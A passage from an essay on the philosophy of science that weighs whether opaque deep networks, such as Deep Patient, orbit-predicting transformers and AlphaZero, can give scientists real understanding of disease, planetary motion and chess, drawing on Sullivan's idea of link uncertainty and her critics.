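Many philosophers would doubt that such a model can help anyone understand disease. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski, for example, hold that people must understand a model before they can use it to understand the world. Sullivan disagrees, because she thinks scientists can do without much of the detail about how a model works. In her view, the main obstacle to understanding is link uncertainty, the lack of evidence connecting the model to the target phenomenon.

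She compares this to a program that computes factorials. The factorial of 4 is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24. A recursive program sets up the whole product, 4 × (3 × (2 × 1)), before it multiplies anything. An iterative program keeps a running product, which goes from 1 to 2, 6 and 24. If a climate model needs factorials, the scientists who use it don't have to know which program is running, because both give the same answer. It would matter to someone who wanted to stop the program halfway and see how far it had got.

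Schelling's checkerboard, where agents move if too few of their neighbours are like them, works the same way. Schelling used coins on a board and others have programmed the model in many ways, but nobody has to track each coin to learn from the result. The model shows only that mild preferences could segregate a city. Limited evidence that they have done so came many years later, when W. A. V. Clark tested the model against real preferences in the early 1990s. The model was unchanged, but people understood segregation better because they had learned more about how residents choose where to live.

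Sullivan accepts that a model can be too opaque to explain anything, as Schelling's program would be for someone who knew only that it turned scattered dots into clusters. But she argues that deep networks are not that opaque, because their developers know how they trained and tested them. Developers can also check roughly which parts of an input matter, for instance with saliency maps, although some of these maps look much the same for an untrained network as for a trained one.

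On her account, Deep Patient shows that schizophrenia can be predicted from past records, but not why particular entries in the records go with the disease. The model's poor performance on diabetes without complications, which should have been easy to predict, suggests how uncertain that link is. Its developers suspected that doctors screen so many people for diabetes at routine check-ups that the number of tests did not help predict who would develop it. If so, the model's successes may depend partly on doctors' decisions to order tests, which doctors often do because they already suspect something. Clinical trials or long-term studies of patients could reduce this uncertainty without anyone examining the network's inner workings.

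### Three equally opaque networks

Sullivan compares Deep Patient with two image classifiers that are about as opaque to support her argument. Esteva and colleagues (2017) trained a network to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, and reported that it outperformed dermatologists. Doctors already know a great deal about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, and they rely largely on appearance when deciding whether to take a biopsy. The network can therefore help them explain to a patient why a mole needs attention. The training photos showed mostly white skin, so the network is unreliable on darker skin, and what people learn from it applies only to part of the population.

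Wang and Kosinski (2018) trained a network on dating-site photos of white Americans to predict whether they described themselves as gay or straight. Given five photos each of a gay person and a straight person, it told them apart 91 per cent of the time for men and 83 per cent for women. They took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and facial features. But many of the clues the network used were cultural, such as grooming and the conventions of profile pictures. Sullivan concludes that the network can't help anyone understand where sexual orientation comes from, although it predicts well and is no more opaque than the melanoma network.

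The comparison is good evidence that the link matters, but weaker evidence that opacity doesn't, because all three networks are equally opaque and we never see what a clearer one would have added. The dating photos suggest that it might have added something, since people could tell that the link was weak partly because they knew something about the model itself, namely that it responded to grooming.

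### Knowing the task without knowing the function

In another paper from 2022, Räz and Beisbart replied that our ignorance about deep networks does limit what we can understand with them. They began with the factorial. People who use a factorial program know a short rule that fixes the right answer for every number. People who use a network that recognizes handwritten digits have no such rule. If each image has 28 × 28 pixels and each pixel is black or white, there are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images, or about 10²³⁶. The standard collection has 60,000 labelled images for training and 10,000 for testing. Nobody can state the right label for all the others, or briefly describe the labels the network would give them. Schelling's model, like the factorial program, differs from a network in this respect, because he chose its rule and could state it in a sentence.

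In *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, a reply to other critics, Sullivan holds that people need to know an algorithm's goal but often don't need to know how it achieves it. This doesn't fully answer the objection. Someone who knows that a program computes factorials can work out what it should return for any number, but knowing that Deep Patient predicts schizophrenia isn't enough to work out what it will or should return for a particular patient.

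Räz and Beisbart also objected to Sullivan's examples of understanding. Beisbart later wrote in *Digging deeper with deep learning?* that Sullivan doesn't consider how-actually explanations, which state what really brings a phenomenon about. Both critics accepted that networks can predict accurately and point researchers towards hypotheses worth testing. But a person could have accurate predictions and hypotheses to test and still not know why anyone develops schizophrenia. Räz and Beisbart doubted that Deep Patient provides even a possible explanation of a disease, because showing that a disease can be predicted doesn't show how it might arise.

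Räz and Beisbart thought that people often can't get from predictions to explanations because they don't know why deep networks predict well. Deep networks can memorise random labels, and existing theories couldn't explain why networks with this ability learn general patterns when the labels are correct. A network might therefore succeed for the wrong reasons, as the pneumonia models did with asthma. Räz and Beisbart hoped that mathematical guarantees about how a network performs on new cases would make this less likely.

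The pneumonia models are a difficult case for that proposal, because the asthma pattern would have held for new patients at the same hospitals. Doctors used outside knowledge to recognise the problem, as Sullivan's view would suggest. But they could do so only because one of the models was readable, which supports her critics.

### When a prediction contains an explanation

In 2025, Beisbart tried to reconcile the two sides. He asked when a person who has used a network to predict an event also understands why the event happened. One of his examples is a set of 32 networks that forecast the weather only slightly less accurately than a leading conventional model, although their developers had built in almost no knowledge of the weather. Suppose that one of them correctly predicts a thunderstorm. Beisbart would reconstruct its prediction as an argument:

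1. The input correctly describes today's weather.
2. Tomorrow's weather depends on today's in the way given by the learned function.
3. Therefore there will be a thunderstorm tomorrow.

To explain the thunderstorm, the argument would have to include something like a law of nature, a cause or a mechanism. The learned function may contain one of these or only correlations, and a meteorologist who has only trained and run the network can't tell which. Users of a conventional forecasting program know that its predictions rest on physical laws because its programmers wrote the equations of fluid motion into it, even though the program can be just as hard to follow.

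The meteorologist might still have reason to think that the network contains the right explanation, for example if it succeeded in an extremely wide range of conditions. Beisbart compares this to trusting that Berta knows where the party is without knowing where it is yourself. To understand the thunderstorm, the meteorologist would have to know the explanation, have good reasons to accept it, and be able to use it to work out what would have happened if today's weather had been different.

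Reducing link uncertainty may not be enough for this. Researchers could have strong evidence that a network tracks real correlations in the weather and still not know whether it contains an explanation.

Scientists can learn more by running a model many times and reasoning about the results, without looking inside it. Beisbart describes a study by Knüsel and Baumberger (2020), who trained a random forest to predict global temperature from changes in the energy flowing into the atmosphere. It reproduced the observed warming only when the inputs included the effect of human greenhouse gas emissions. If the model is accurate, this is evidence that emissions caused at least part of the warming.

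The inference also depends on knowing enough about the climate to rule out that the emissions input is standing in for some other cause that researchers left out. Scientists know from physics how greenhouse gases warm the atmosphere, which the model doesn't describe.

On Beisbart's account, both sides are partly right. Running a network once doesn't usually explain what it predicts, but people can use an opaque network to discover something that belongs in an explanation. This removes much of the disagreement about the word "understanding", but researchers still have to decide in each case whether to examine the network more closely or collect more evidence about the world.

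### Relationships in the data

In *Understanding from Deep Learning Models in Context*, Shech and Tamir (2023) give a more modest account of what people can learn from these models. They propose that the target of understanding is "the relationship(s) of features represented by the data". On this account, Deep Patient would help people understand how earlier entries in medical records relate to later diagnoses, but people shouldn't expect it to explain why an entry is predictive. Shech and Tamir think that analysing a network's hidden layers can improve this kind of understanding.

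In her reply, Sullivan accepts that relationships in the data are sometimes what scientists want to understand. But she thinks scientists usually treat them as a means to understanding the world, as they do with other kinds of model. A trained model may suggest an explanation, which researchers then support with evidence from elsewhere. If people stopped at the data, they would give up a goal that many machine-learning researchers have.

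The two sides agree that a trained model doesn't establish causes by itself. They disagree mainly about whether an explanation that later research confirms counts as understanding gained with the model. The hypothesis is also ambiguous about which relationships it refers to. For example, someone could analyse the rent model perfectly and still miss how rooms and rents are related in the listings.

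Shech and Tamir also distinguish two ways a link can fail. Researchers may lack evidence for it, or the data and the model may not represent what they want to understand. Sullivan largely welcomes this distinction and gives the asthma pattern as an example. The pattern was real but did not represent what doctors wanted to know, so more records of the same kind would only have confirmed the pattern.

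### Predicting planets without learning gravity

It is hard to test these views on schizophrenia, because nobody knows the full explanation that a network might contain. Planetary orbits are a better test, since people do know it. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus, and used this to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet,

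F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

Newton's and Kepler's methods can give the same prediction in different ways. Suppose a planet circles the sun at a distance of 1, in units where G times the sun's mass is also 1, and we record its position every 0.2 units of time. It was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0). With no force, it would repeat its last step and reach (1.020, 0.199). The sun's pull shifts it inwards by about 0.2² = 0.04, to (0.980, 0.199), back on the circle. Newton's method therefore needs only the last two positions and the force, whereas Kepler's method fits an ellipse to many past positions and continues along it.

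In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would learn Newton's mechanics. They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the planets' next positions. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

They trained the network a little further on new tasks and examined how it generalised, instead of looking for forces inside it. They reasoned that a model that had learned Newton's mechanics should need only a few examples to learn a task that depends on it. For one test, they made 100 small sets of examples in which the right answer was a simple function of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The model often gave similar answers for orbits that differed greatly in these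 quantities, and different answers for orbits that were nearly the same.

They also asked for the forces themselves. For our own solar system, they supplied 1 per cent of the true values, and the model's answers for the rest were poor. A simple method that had the true masses, positions and velocities did well with the same share of examples. They then trained the model to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that its answers followed. On five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was

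F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))

which doesn't depend on distance at all, and neither do two of the others. When the researchers ran the same search on answers from a method that used the true quantities, it found Newton's law every time.

Missing information about the planets' masses doesn't explain the failures. A light planet's path around a heavy sun doesn't depend on the planet's own mass, so nobody could calculate the force on the planet from its path alone, and a test that required this would be unfair. In the test on our solar system, Vafa and colleagues avoided this problem by scaling the forces in each orbit so that the largest was 1, which removes the effect of the masses. In the test with formulas, they supplied two true values from every test system. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the results were about as poor.

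Similar tests on models trained on the board game Othello give some idea of what such models learn instead. These models usually chose legal moves. After further training to reconstruct the board, they often got it wrong, but the legal moves on the wrong board were frequently the same as on the real one. The models had learned enough about the board to choose a legal move, which was what their original training rewarded.

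### Kepler's method or Newton's

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the orbit model received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and represented each interval by a separate token, like a word in a vocabulary. The model had to learn from the data which intervals were next to each other, and it learned this only roughly. Without accurate positions, it couldn't calculate accurate distances or forces.

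Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on ordinary numerical coordinates, with some noise added to keep small errors from building up. They varied how many past positions the model could use, then tested how well a weighted sum of its internal activity could predict the forces and the shape of the ellipse. The table gives the R² of the best weighted sum.

| Past positions available | Forces | Shape of the ellipse |
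|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network represented what Newton's method needs when it had two positions, and what Kepler's method needs when it had 100. The models with more positions also predicted orbits better, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Choosing between these models by accuracy alone would therefore have meant rejecting the one that represented force most clearly.

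This task was easier than the original one because every sun in these simulations has the same mass, so the force per unit of the planet's mass depends only on the planet's position. The researchers also had to know about forces and ellipses before they could look for them, and the network doesn't output any law. They chose two positions because Newton's law requires two, although this gave the network much less information than the law itself would have.

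Beisbart raises a similar point about a study by Lemos and colleagues (2023), who trained a network on real observations of the solar system. They recovered Newton's law of gravitation from it, along with the masses of the bodies. But they had designed the network around forces between pairs of bodies and built in Newton's second and third laws of motion. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out", while acknowledging that the work was a significant achievement. The researchers had not built in the law of gravitation itself, so recovering it went beyond what they had assumed.

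The experiment by Vafa and colleagues is a problem for the idea that people can understand a phenomenon with any model that predicts it well. The model predicted the orbits almost perfectly, yet nobody could have learned the law of gravitation from its force predictions. Sullivan could reply that predictions alone don't establish a link, and that there was none here between gravitation and what the model learned. This reply fits her definition, but researchers had to study the model to discover that the link was missing. The result also fits Shech and Tamir's hypothesis, because the data contained positions and no forces.

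Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, asks whether networks themselves understand what they predict. On his account, a network understands a property of a system if it contains an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, has a stable connection to the system and supports reliable prediction. He argues that deep networks often meet this standard, but that their understanding is "fractured", meaning that it doesn't match the symbols scientists use for the system, doesn't explicitly reduce phenomena to simpler ones and unifies them only weakly. The five force laws are a good example of weak unification. Even if a network understands something in this sense, the people who use it may not.

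### New ideas for grandmasters

In the orbit experiments, researchers knew what they were looking for. Others have studied AlphaZero to try to learn things about chess that people didn't already know. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human player. Earlier, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) had found many human chess concepts in the program's internal activity, although its training included no human games. To find concepts that people lack, researchers needed a method that didn't start from a list of known ones.

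Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, represented a concept as a vector, a direction in the activity of one layer of the network. They looked for vectors related to AlphaZero's plans, using both the network and the program's search through possible continuations. Among the vectors that satisfied the constraints for a concept, they chose the one that minimised

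‖v‖₁ = |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|

This favours vectors in which most of the numbers are zero, so that the concept contains little irrelevant information.

They kept only concepts that they could teach to another AI system that lacked them, then filtered these for novelty. For each concept, they tried to rebuild its vector from patterns of activity that human games produced in the network, and again from patterns that AlphaZero's own games produced:

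novelty = error with human games − error with AlphaZero's games

If the errors were 0.5 and 0.3, for example, the novelty would be 0.2. They kept a concept only if its novelty was positive for every number of patterns they used, which removed another 27.1 per cent of the concepts. A concept that passes this test is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones, but a human player may still have thought of it.

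Four grandmasters then tried to learn the concepts. One was rated between 2600 and 2700 and the others between 2700 and 2800, which puts them among the best players in the world. Each solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for the same puzzles, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. The 2023 preprint gives the scores as percentages, from which we can work out the number of correct answers.

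| Grandmaster | Puzzles in each test | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0 (0%) | 5 (42%) |
| 2 | 12 | 4 (33%) | 7 (58%) |
| 3 | 12 | 3 (25%) | 5 (42%) |
| 4 | 16 | 6 (38%) | 7 (44%) |

Together, they improved from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) conclude in the *PNAS* version of their paper, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, that machine-guided discovery and teaching are possible at the highest human level.

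One of the puzzles shows what the players could learn. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero's line moves it to g5 first, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3. The bishop ends up on the same square, but the pawn's move has weakened the position around Black's king. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still get the better game, a sacrifice that loses if the pawn hasn't moved. After seeing AlphaZero's calculations, the grandmaster could explain what difference the pawn made when asked a what-if question about the position. The grandmaster had solved none of the first four puzzles on this concept, but solved two of the four new ones.

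The study was small and had no comparison group, and the fourth grandmaster gained only one correct answer. The grandmasters may have improved because they got used to AlphaZero's style, or because the later puzzles happened to be easier. To find out whether the vectors helped, researchers would need to compare these players with others who studied AlphaZero puzzles chosen another way. The scores also measure agreement with AlphaZero, not results in games. But they may understate what the players learned, since Schut and colleagues report that grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the later puzzles and then chose a different one.

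If the improvement is real, it supports Sullivan's view of what the players needed, because they studied positions and moves and didn't have to know anything about vectors or layers. The link between the model and its target was also unusually strong, because AlphaZero plays by the same rules as people and anyone who doubts one of its moves can analyse what follows. But the researchers had to analyse the network's activity to choose the puzzles. They could describe the concept behind the bishop move only in general terms, as improving a player's own pieces while restricting the opponent's, so the players had to learn most of it from examples.

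To check a new pattern from Deep Patient, doctors would have to follow other patients, perhaps for years, or run a trial, because they could not replay the same patient's illness. They would also have to rule out that the pattern came from how doctors order tests, a problem that has no equivalent in chess.
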